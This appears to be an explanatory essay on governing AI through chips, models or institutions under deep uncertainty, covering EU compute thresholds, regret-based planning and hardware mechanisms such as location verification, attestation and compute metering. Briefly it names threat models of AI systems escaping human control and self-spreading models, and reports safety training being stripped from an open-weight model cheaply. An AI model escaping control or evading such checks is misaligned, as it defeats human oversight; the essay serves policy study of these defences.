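# Governing AI through chips, models or institutions when future risks are deeply uncertain

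## Three places to control AI, and what deep uncertainty means

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through law, technical measures and the policies of the companies that make it. Proposals differ in where they apply control. Compute governance acts on computing power, mainly the specialised chips in AI data centres. Model-level governance acts on the AI model and the software around it. Institutional governance acts on people and organisations, through laws, audits, licences, liability and treaties. Experts cannot say which dangers AI will bring and roughly when, and they disagree about how to estimate the odds. This makes choosing among the approaches a case of deep uncertainty rather than an ordinary policy problem. Deep uncertainty has its own literature and its own standards for a good plan.

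### From chip factory to user

Building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, starts with chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. A manufacturer makes the chips from a design by a company such as Nvidia, and buyers connect thousands of them in a data centre. Compute governance applies mostly at this stage, when the thing to control is still a physical product from a small number of makers. A government can restrict who may buy the chips, require data-centre operators to report their largest customers, or require functions in the hardware that record or limit its use.

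The developer then uses the data centre to train the model, which starts out as a vast set of more or less random numbers called weights or parameters. A program gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Model-level governance begins at this stage, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training text and, in later rounds, train the model to refuse certain requests.

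Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so much of model-level governance consists of guarding that file and testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before deciding who gets access. Some developers instead publish the weights. These models are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them.

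Inference is the stage when people use the finished model. Producing a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, though answers to millions of users add up. At this stage, the developer can filter requests and replies or close a user's account. Chip controls can also apply to inference, provided someone can identify the hardware the model runs on.

Institutions can govern AI at any stage of its development and use. A legislature can require a licence before training starts, an auditor can inspect the developer's safety procedures, and a court can award damages long after a user has done harm. Some institutional measures don't involve the AI system at all. For example, faster outbreak detection helps a health service whether or not someone used a chatbot to help cause the outbreak.

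### Rules on paper and rules in the chip

The categories overlap in practice, as they do in the European Union's AI Act. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13).

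The EU uses that figure as a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The Commission has estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions. According to its *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

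The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as a criterion because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. They use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose, but their examples include a model trained with ten times that amount that doesn't qualify because it can only transcribe speech. People also dispute how well such thresholds track danger.

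The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an institutional rule expressed in units of compute, and its consequences are mostly model-level tests and safeguards. The chips do not enforce the threshold themselves, so the developer adds up its own operations and tells the Commission, which has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026. An export control is also an institutional rule. It forbids a sale or a shipment, and it works only to the extent that sellers obey and customs officers catch those who don't. It does not restrict what a chip computes after crossing the border.

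A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports, verifies or limits the chip's use. It might prevent the chip from running without a valid licence, or answer a timed signal so that a server can check the chip's approximate location. A chip could not apply the EU's compute threshold on its own, because it does only a tiny share of a training run and cannot measure the total. Another system would have to collect the counts from all the chips and add them up.

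People often confuse written rules about chips with limits built into the chips, because both are called compute governance. They then misapply evidence about one to the other. Reports of smuggled chips are evidence about export controls, but they are little help in judging whether a lock inside the chip would hold. Similarly, a parliament's passing a threshold is no reason to think that hardware can enforce one. Built-in limits usually depend on written rules, though not the reverse, because a manufacturer has little reason to add a limit unless a law or a large customer demands it.

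### What nobody can agree on

Much of the research on deep uncertainty began at RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how to model the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. This is worse than ordinary risk, where the probabilities are known. A casino, for example, cannot predict the next card but can calculate the odds because it knows what is in the deck.

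AI fits every part of the definition. First, it is unclear which harms to expect. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) uses the three categories of harm in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They are malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions; and systemic effects, such as lost jobs and concentrated power. These harms have different causes, and people disagree widely about how much each one matters.

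It is just as unclear who would cause the harm. It could be a criminal, a hostile state, a careless company or nobody in particular. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many products rely on the same few models, so a small defect in one model can spread through every service built on it. They criticize the AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the effects of a cascade through connected systems are hard to foresee.

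The amount of computing power that a dangerous system would need is uncertain too. The compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises. Its particular abilities do not follow that curve, and some have appeared abruptly. More recent gains have come partly from work after the main training run and from extra computation at inference. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete.

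As for timing, the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, published scenarios in 2026 for AI progress up to 2030. According to Xavier, they range from progress stalling to progress speeding up. The OECD assigned them no probabilities and judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out. A regulator who expected a stall could consult for years, while one who expected acceleration would want legal powers and trained inspectors already in place. Expert forecasts have not settled such questions. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models.

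### Planning without agreed odds

The usual way to make a policy decision is to predict and then act. Analysts assign a probability to each possible future, multiply it by the value of a policy's results in that future, add up the products and recommend the policy with the highest total. This works well when the probabilities are sound. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under deep uncertainty, relying on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

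An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a government can wait, prepare (by hiring inspectors and passing reporting rules, without limiting anyone yet) or restrict AI development now. It scores each policy out of ten in each of two possible futures.

| Policy | Harm never comes | Serious harm comes early | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Prepare | 8 | 6 | 3 |
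| Restrict now | 3 | 9 | 7 |

An adviser who puts the chance of early harm at 10 per cent will recommend waiting, which has an expected score of 9. A colleague who puts it at 70 per cent will recommend restriction, which has an expected score of 7.2. They agree on every number in the table but recommend opposite policies because they disagree about that chance, and neither can prove their estimate. In public, this kind of disagreement soon becomes an argument about forecasts.

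Policies can instead be compared by their regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. Waiting has no regret if harm never comes and a regret of 9 if it comes early. Preparing is not the best policy in either future, but its regret never exceeds 3. It is the robust choice, meaning that it does acceptably well across the plausible futures, and the two advisers could both accept it without resolving their disagreement.

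Preparing also has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice available until more is known. A government that already has inspectors and a register of large data centres can decide later whether to impose limits, without first spending a year or two creating them. To keep that option, it has to pay the inspectors' salaries, much like an insurance premium.

In an adaptive plan, the planners choose a first step, name the signs they will watch for, and decide beforehand what they will do if a sign appears. Xavier proposes "if-then" triggers of this kind for public bodies, so that a certain capability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access rules or an independent review. His framework synthesizes other people's reports, and he has not tested it.

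This method still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to go in the table, which amounts to making a rough probability estimate. The result also depends on the scores. If preparing had much larger drawbacks than it seemed to, and scored 2 instead of 8 in the future without harm, its largest regret would be 8, and restriction would have the smallest maximum regret. So whether a form of AI control is robust depends on how large its drawbacks would be in the futures where nobody needs it, which critics of a proposal will often dispute.

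### Five yardsticks

Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity theory to set out three requirements for regulating AI under these conditions. Complexity theory is the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to infer from the parts alone.

Their first requirement is the capacity to act early and at scale. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before anyone has good data and may do little once the data are in. Delay can be far worse than haste, because the harm multiplies while the cost of precaution only adds up. If a fault doubled its damage every month, six months of delay would multiply the damage by 64, whereas six months of extra testing would cost six times as much as one month. Acting at scale means that a measure has to work everywhere a system is used, so they expect that automated checks may have to replace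 manual ones.

This argument relies heavily on the pandemic comparison. Kolt and colleagues say that the costs of precaution are "often" linear, which seems right for a few additional safety tests. It's less obvious for a ban on large training runs, where the forgone benefits could compound too. They accept that the case depends on how tightly AI systems connect to other systems, and they leave the analysis of particular settings to future research.

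Rules should also be responsive, changing as the facts change. Existing frameworks vary in how easily they can be changed. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 was easy to alter, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but it obliges the Commission to adjust the compute threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Neither specified what evidence should prompt a change. Kolt and colleagues rather approve of this, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency and officials therefore need discretion. Their view is in tension with the case for automatic triggers, which prevent officials under pressure from putting off a decision. Whether discretion or automatic triggers are better probably depends on how much one trusts the officials.

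The third requirement concerns risk thresholds, meaning how much evidence of danger should be enough for a regulator to step in. A compute threshold is only one way to set a risk threshold, and a crude one. Regulators who wait for conclusive proof may get it only when action has become costlier or less effective. Kolt and colleagues would let them act on less conclusive evidence, for instance by tightening safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. But according to Xavier, the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns in its account of the "evidence dilemma" that early action may entrench weak or badly aimed measures.

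That warning is a reason to add reversibility as a fourth yardstick. A measure is reversible if people can undo it and its side effects without too much loss. This differs from responsiveness, because an agency may be able to tighten a rule within a week but be unable to restore the industry that the rule drove abroad. The yardstick also applies to inaction, since a government that lets developers publish a dangerous model's weights cannot later reverse the release.

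The last yardstick is the cost if the risk never comes, shown in the first column of the table above. It includes the money spent on compliance, the useful products that nobody built, and any power to monitor or switch off other people's computers that officials keep after the reason for it has gone. Keeping this cost low can conflict with acting early, because the measures ready on the first day of an emergency tend to be those that somebody paid for and installed years before anyone knew whether there would be one.

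## The case for starting with chips

Supporters of compute governance are willing to accept some of that burden in advance. They argue that chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, and that a government can prepare to control them before it knows which danger it will face. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain what makes chips easy to control. The nineteen co-authors included researchers at universities, policy institutes and OpenAI.

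Sastry and colleagues begin with the importance of compute, citing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that simple methods with more compute have repeatedly overtaken systems that relied on knowledge researchers had built in by hand. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues think compute differs from these in four ways that help a regulator.

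### Why chips are easier to control than software

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Amazon, for example, announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Eight of these chips and their supporting hardware use about 10 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A building with that demand needs permits and a large grid connection, and analysts can usually find it in satellite images, whereas a new training method leaves no such trace. However, finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, and most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose machines, so a regulator needs the operator's records to learn more.

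Compute is also excludable, meaning that its owner can stop others from using it. A chip running one customer's work is unavailable to everyone else, and the owner can disconnect that customer at any time. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them, and the copies remain after the original is taken down. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A thief who stole a model's weights could run them on a few chips, probably without a regulator noticing. Sastry and colleagues therefore doubt that rules on the use of AI could prevent the worst harms without rules on its development, which still requires a large data centre.

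Regulators can measure compute more easily than most other inputs. Inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has a known top speed. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves 30 per cent of that. At this rate the 20,000-chip cluster would take about 20 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than six months to reach 10^26. An inspector who knew only how many chips an owner had and how long they had run could estimate the largest training run the owner could have completed. Nobody can do a similar calculation for talent, since measures such as citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will contribute.

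Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip. Each of these stages is a choke point, where control affects everyone further down the chain. These market shares are several years old, but Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated in *The Closing Window* (2026).

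Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

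These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Trained models score high on concentration, presumably because few developers can build the best ones, so the table also partly supports controlling models through their developers. But a developer can control a model only as long as nobody copies its weights.

Controls on AI chips could also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules that applied only to them would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles, which would limit the disruption if the feared harm never occurred.

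### The argument from uncertainty

The four properties show that governments could control compute. They don't show that governments should start there when nobody knows what the danger will be. Supporters have a separate argument for that, which goes roughly as follows:

1. **Many different harms depend on large-scale compute.** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider terrorists using AI to develop weapons, AI systems escaping human control, armies rushing unreliable systems into service, and one country suddenly gaining a decisive advantage. They call all of these risks speculative to some degree. But in each case the worry is mostly about the most capable models, and developers train those on very large numbers of chips.

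2. **A government can control compute without knowing which harm will come.** Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where engineers have long records of accidents and know how aircraft fail. Testers can check an AI model only for the dangerous abilities they think of. A compute threshold applies to every sufficiently large training run, including one that produces an ability nobody thought to test for, and it applies before the model exists.

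3. **Officials can change the rules later if the hardware is flexible.** Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a secure processor and enclosure around an AI chip that can check or enforce rules. Its owner might have to install an update every three months. An update could replace a limit on the size of training runs with a requirement to test models during training, for example, and nobody would have to build a new chip or negotiate a new treaty.

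4. **Hardware takes years to develop and replace, so the capacity has to exist before anyone can prove the need for it.** Petrie and colleagues expect that sufficiently secure devices could take several years to develop. Meanwhile manufacturers keep selling chips without them. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, notes that the more of these older chips there are, the harder it becomes to replace or retrofit them.

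The conclusion, based on option value, is that governments should develop the capacity now and decide later how to use it. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG may prove excessive or arrive too late, but they write that it is likely enough to be useful to justify the research.

The law deals with most harm by punishing it afterwards, so the argument for starting with chips also has to explain why we shouldn't rely on that. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out an early version of the design, argues that a large enough catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless. Sastry and colleagues agree, and would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. They think ordinary penalties are adequate for much of the rest.

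### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines how governments could lose the option of restricting AI. He wants the major governments to still be able to restrict it enough if they come to believe it is too dangerous, but he does not ask them to decide today whether it is.

Different developments could end that ability depending on how governments would use it, so Barnett assumes a particular regime, based on a proposed international agreement he co-wrote. States would ban training above a compute threshold. Owners of AI clusters above a certain size would have to move them into monitored data centres, where mechanisms in the hardware would check for banned training. Officials would track new chips to ensure they went only to those data centres. Governments would also restrict research that made the threshold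 less effective, such as work on getting more capability from less compute. Each state would let its rivals verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

The regime concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, officials would have to watch small clusters as well. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even an honest developer would struggle to prove to a rival country that no copy remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training.

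Barnett argues that the regime matters even to people who don't want a halt, because slowing or steering AI would require largely the same infrastructure. A government that slowed development by, for example, letting the largest training run grow only a little each year would need to know where the large clusters were and how much computation each run used. A government that wanted to steer development might require certain safety techniques in every large run, and it would have to find those runs first. A ban would require the same knowledge. In all three cases, a government that restrained its own companies would want evidence that its rivals were doing the same.

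This argument is convincing for finding chips and counting operations, but less so for checking the details of training. A government can verify a halt without understanding the software if inspectors see that the chips are disconnected. But to check that a developer used an approved safety technique, inspectors must examine the training itself, preferably without exposing trade secrets. Barnett also says that comprehensive monitoring may be of little direct use to governments that accept less assurance and rely on legal liability or companies' own reports.

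He identifies fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| **Training threshold** | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and more computation at inference | Training across many scattered clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
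| **Dangerous models** | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of one; release of models that can run and spread without human help | | |
| **Politics** | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

Barnett rates five of the pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. These ratings are his own judgement, and he does not estimate how likely each pathway is. The five hardest to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot reliably take back. This fits the low scores that Sastry and colleagues gave algorithms and trained models. Governments can in principle find and collect chips, although Barnett is less confident of this in his text than in his ratings. He writes that widespread proliferation of hardware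 might be effectively irreversible.

The pathways also reinforce one another. If governments lose track of many chips, for example, training across scattered clusters becomes a greater threat because more unmonitored hardware is available. Hostility between the United States and China could speed up the development of dangerous models and make inspections harder to agree on.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return on any of these pathways. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. He therefore advises governments to act early, and makes five recommendations:

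- **Track existing AI hardware.** States should look for stockpiles of chips and do more to prevent smuggling. They could require new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips.
- **Keep the supply chain concentrated.** They should allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places that are likely to accept verification later.
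- **Develop ways to monitor chips.** The mechanisms should distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by other states.
- **Track AI capabilities.** Developers should have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and hardware stockpiles, and the law should protect employees who expose wrongdoing. Governments could also station inspectors at AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.
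- **Engage in diplomacy.** The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main AI data centres are.

Barnett says that these steps do not amount to a halt and would cost relatively little today. Because they are not a halt, they would not stop the developments that he considers hardest to reverse. A government could follow all five recommendations while researchers went on making algorithms more efficient and a company trained a dangerous model. The government would have more warning and better tools, but it would still have to use them before those developments made them useless. Because there is no visible point of no return, governments have a reason to act early, but nobody can be sure that acting now is early enough.

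### Monitoring or prohibition

People who want to start with chips disagree about how far to go. Some think governments should be able to see who has large amounts of compute and verify claims about its use. Others think governments should also prohibit some training runs and build the prohibition into the hardware.

Sastry and colleagues are much more confident about the modest version. To improve visibility, they suggest that cloud companies report very large users and that countries set up an international register of AI chips. They also discuss changing who gets compute, for instance through a public reserve that would buy chips and release them gradually. For enforcement, they consider limiting how many chips can work together and requiring several parties to approve a large training run with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They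 call such technical enforcement "highly speculative" and present it as a subject for research.

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues express this caution just as clearly in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work. They call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could also help authoritarian governments. They also consider it healthy to suspect that a paper co-written by several OpenAI employees favours AI developers.

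Others present verification as a way to avoid restrictions. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that it could ease the conflict between giving many people access to powerful AI and keeping it secure. The flexHEG report, which they co-wrote with Petrie, describes an international system that would only verify compliance. A chip might prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure. If the run had exceeded the limit, other states would decide how to respond.

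Petrie and colleagues think an agreement of this kind could last. In their simple game-theoretic model, states are better off keeping to the agreement if three conditions hold. Others must detect a violation quickly enough that the violator has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. Developing AI without coordination must carry at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. States must also value victory at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

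If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then breaking the agreement is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. At these limits, a state would gain almost nothing by cheating. Faster detection would lower the first number and make cheating less attractive, so verification could help preserve the agreement even if it blocked nothing. But the second and third numbers depend on what leaders believe, and a leader who considered the risk negligible might still cheat.

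Al Ramiah and colleagues, who include a member of the campaign group PauseAI, make a strong version of the case for starting with chips. They propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls, tracking and limits built into chips. They want dangerous training to be "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". The 2024 flexHEG memo is similarly ambitious, requiring that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

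The main argument for enforcing rules automatically is that some groups and states will break a rule even if others can detect the violation. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which may be able to resist it. They describe a version of flexHEG that would enforce rules automatically, and several states would have to approve any changes. But a country that could make its own chips could gradually leave the system by making them without the device.

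Barnett's position has elements of both versions. He wants to keep open the option of a regime based on prohibition, but most of what he recommends now is monitoring and preparation. The exception is the chip that stops working if it cannot confirm its location, which is a form of enforcement from the day of sale.

A register of chips can be useful even if it misses some, while a hardware lock may give false confidence if a hostile state can break it. The lock also leaves officials with more power than a register would if the danger never appears. But a government that has only built a monitoring system may see a dangerous training run in another country and have no means of stopping it.

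### How much depends on compute

The argument from uncertainty depends on several premises that evidence could disprove. The best supported is the claim about lead times. Chip factories take years and billions of dollars to build, and new hardware security also takes time to develop. The flexHEG memo of August 2024 expressed hope that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues still expected a highly secure version to take several years. But long lead times strengthen the case for starting early only if the hardware can be ready before the danger arrives.

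Whether chips can be flexible enough is an engineering question, but it is already clear that new rules can deal only with things the hardware can measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone using AI to search for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation may be the same whether that person wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, so no update would let the chip distinguish the two uses.

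A compute threshold doesn't require anyone to predict a particular harm, but someone still has to set it and keep lowering it as developers learn to do more with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of models' capabilities to decide how far to lower it, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Their proposal therefore still depends on judging how capable models are, although they rejected capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because such tests can miss unknown dangers.

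The weakest premise is that the serious harms all depend on large-scale compute. Sastry and colleagues themselves provide some of the best evidence against it. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins using fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute used for models such as GPT-4. A similarly specialized model could be dangerous. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one graphics processor and $200. Training the original took far more compute, but a rule on large training runs does not restrict people who alter a published model.

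The American executive order of 2023 shows why this is a problem for the argument from uncertainty. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower limit made sense because officials already feared that such models could help people design biological weapons. So for small models, they had to know which harm to look for. Applying the lower limit to every model would have covered many harmless ones.

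Supporters who describe compute controls as robust to unknown risks assume that those risks will come from models that need a great deal of compute. If they are right, a government has good reason to start with chips even when it is quite uncertain whether to expect a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a loss of control. But relying on chip controls makes it more important to know how much compute a harmful model will need. If a small model causes the harm, a government that relied on chip controls alone would do no better than one that waited, and would have spent more. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit, and say that compute governance best suits risks from a small number of very compute-intensive models. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect flexHEG to govern only the most compute-intensive part of AI development.

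## How chip-level controls work and how ready they are

Proposed chip controls range from checking roughly where a chip is to slowing it down while it runs. The less intrusive ones mostly use technology that companies already sell, but they reveal little. The more intrusive ones could enforce rules on AI training, but they exist mainly as designs, simulations and partial prototypes.

As with flexHEG, none of them can provide evidence about a model's purpose. Hardware can provide evidence about where a computation took place, how large it was and sometimes what kind it was.

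### Checking where a chip is

Location verification, the idea behind both a tracking tool from Nvidia and the Chip Security Act in the United States, is the least intrusive of the main mechanisms. It has three steps:

1. A server at a known place (a landmark) sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the signature.
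3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms that the right chip replied and that the reply is not an old one.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a landmark and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and equipment along the route adds delay. Several landmarks can narrow down the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

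Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply shows that the chip is close. A slow reply may just mean that the network is busy. Petrie and colleagues expect the method to be accurate to about the country level, which is often enough for export controls. The check locates whichever device holds the secret key, so it is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

The check can also be fairly private. In one version, the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay and reports only whether it is in a permitted area. In a stricter version, the chip works at reduced capacity until it can confirm its location.

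Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, considers a software version of location verification feasible in the near term (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already contains security hardware that could sign the chip's replies to the landmarks.

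Location verification could show that a chip has left the country its buyer named, but not what the chip is computing or for whom. A chip can stay in an approved data centre while a customer on another continent rents it over the internet.

### Checking what a chip is running

Attestation provides evidence of what software a chip has loaded. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. It then produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a genuine chip produced the statement and that nobody has altered it. The H100 already does this, which lets cloud customers check that a rented machine will keep their data private.

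The same signatures could help document how a developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe work on such records by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software present at the start, and another key signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Other researchers have proposed "proof of training", in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training. An inspector then reruns short stretches of training to check whether the stated data lead from one snapshot to the next.

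These records cover only the work the developer submits. A chip that can attest to running approved software can also run other software without attesting to it. To prove it has no secret project, a developer would have to account for all its chips. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and signed records cover 290,000 of them. At the training speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the other 10,000 chip-days would allow about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would not know what the chips did in that time, but they could rule out a secret training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that data centre that month.

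Attestation has so far been hard to extend to large clusters. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's early version worked on a single server, while the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support more. A year later, Ansari still called scale the central limitation, but cited the same flexHEG research, so the claim is weak evidence about the newest chips.

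Chip-level controls are harder to use internationally because a country may not trust the company that made its rival's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares several layers of verification and concludes that security features on the chip offer the most transparency. It also finds that these features have unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and that countries might need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

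A data-centre operator can get some evidence of what a customer is running even if the customer provides no signed records. Training a large model tends to draw a lot of power for a long time and produce heavy traffic between chips, and programs called workload classifiers look for such patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements of power, network traffic, memory use and chip activity.

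That figure comes from cooperative settings, where the operator can collect good measurements and nobody tries to mislead the program. According to Ansari, researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads a training run across several providers.

Even when customers are honest, a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other work. It will find 19 of the 20 training runs, but it will also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs. Fewer than a third of the flagged jobs will be training runs. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it automatically shuts down the customer's chips.

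Power use alone is a cruder signal of AI training. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, drew a steady 150 kilowatts or so, and a climate simulation can draw as much. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the measurements and examining them again when better classifiers become available, so a developer who escaped detection at first might still be caught later. They also suggest that devices could keep logs locally, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and release them only after an incident. Old records are useful when future risks are unknown, because officials could search them for patterns that no one had thought important when the data was recorded. But these later checks would happen after training was over, and the developer might already have released the model.

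### Counting and licensing computation

On-chip metering measures how much computation a chip has done. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the chip's owner wants to cheat.

It is also difficult to add up the counts from thousands of chips, as a compute threshold would require. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each result carried only a running total, chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000, because its own 2,000 would be counted twice.

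Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a list with a separate entry for every chip. Each chip attaches its list to the data it sends, and the receiving chip keeps the higher figure for each entry. In the example, chip A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips in a cluster normally exchange.

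The total must also include the computation used to produce any data brought in from outside the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor certify such data, or that the system accept it only after a delay. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations and a new run could build on an old one only after three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to accumulate 10^27 operations.

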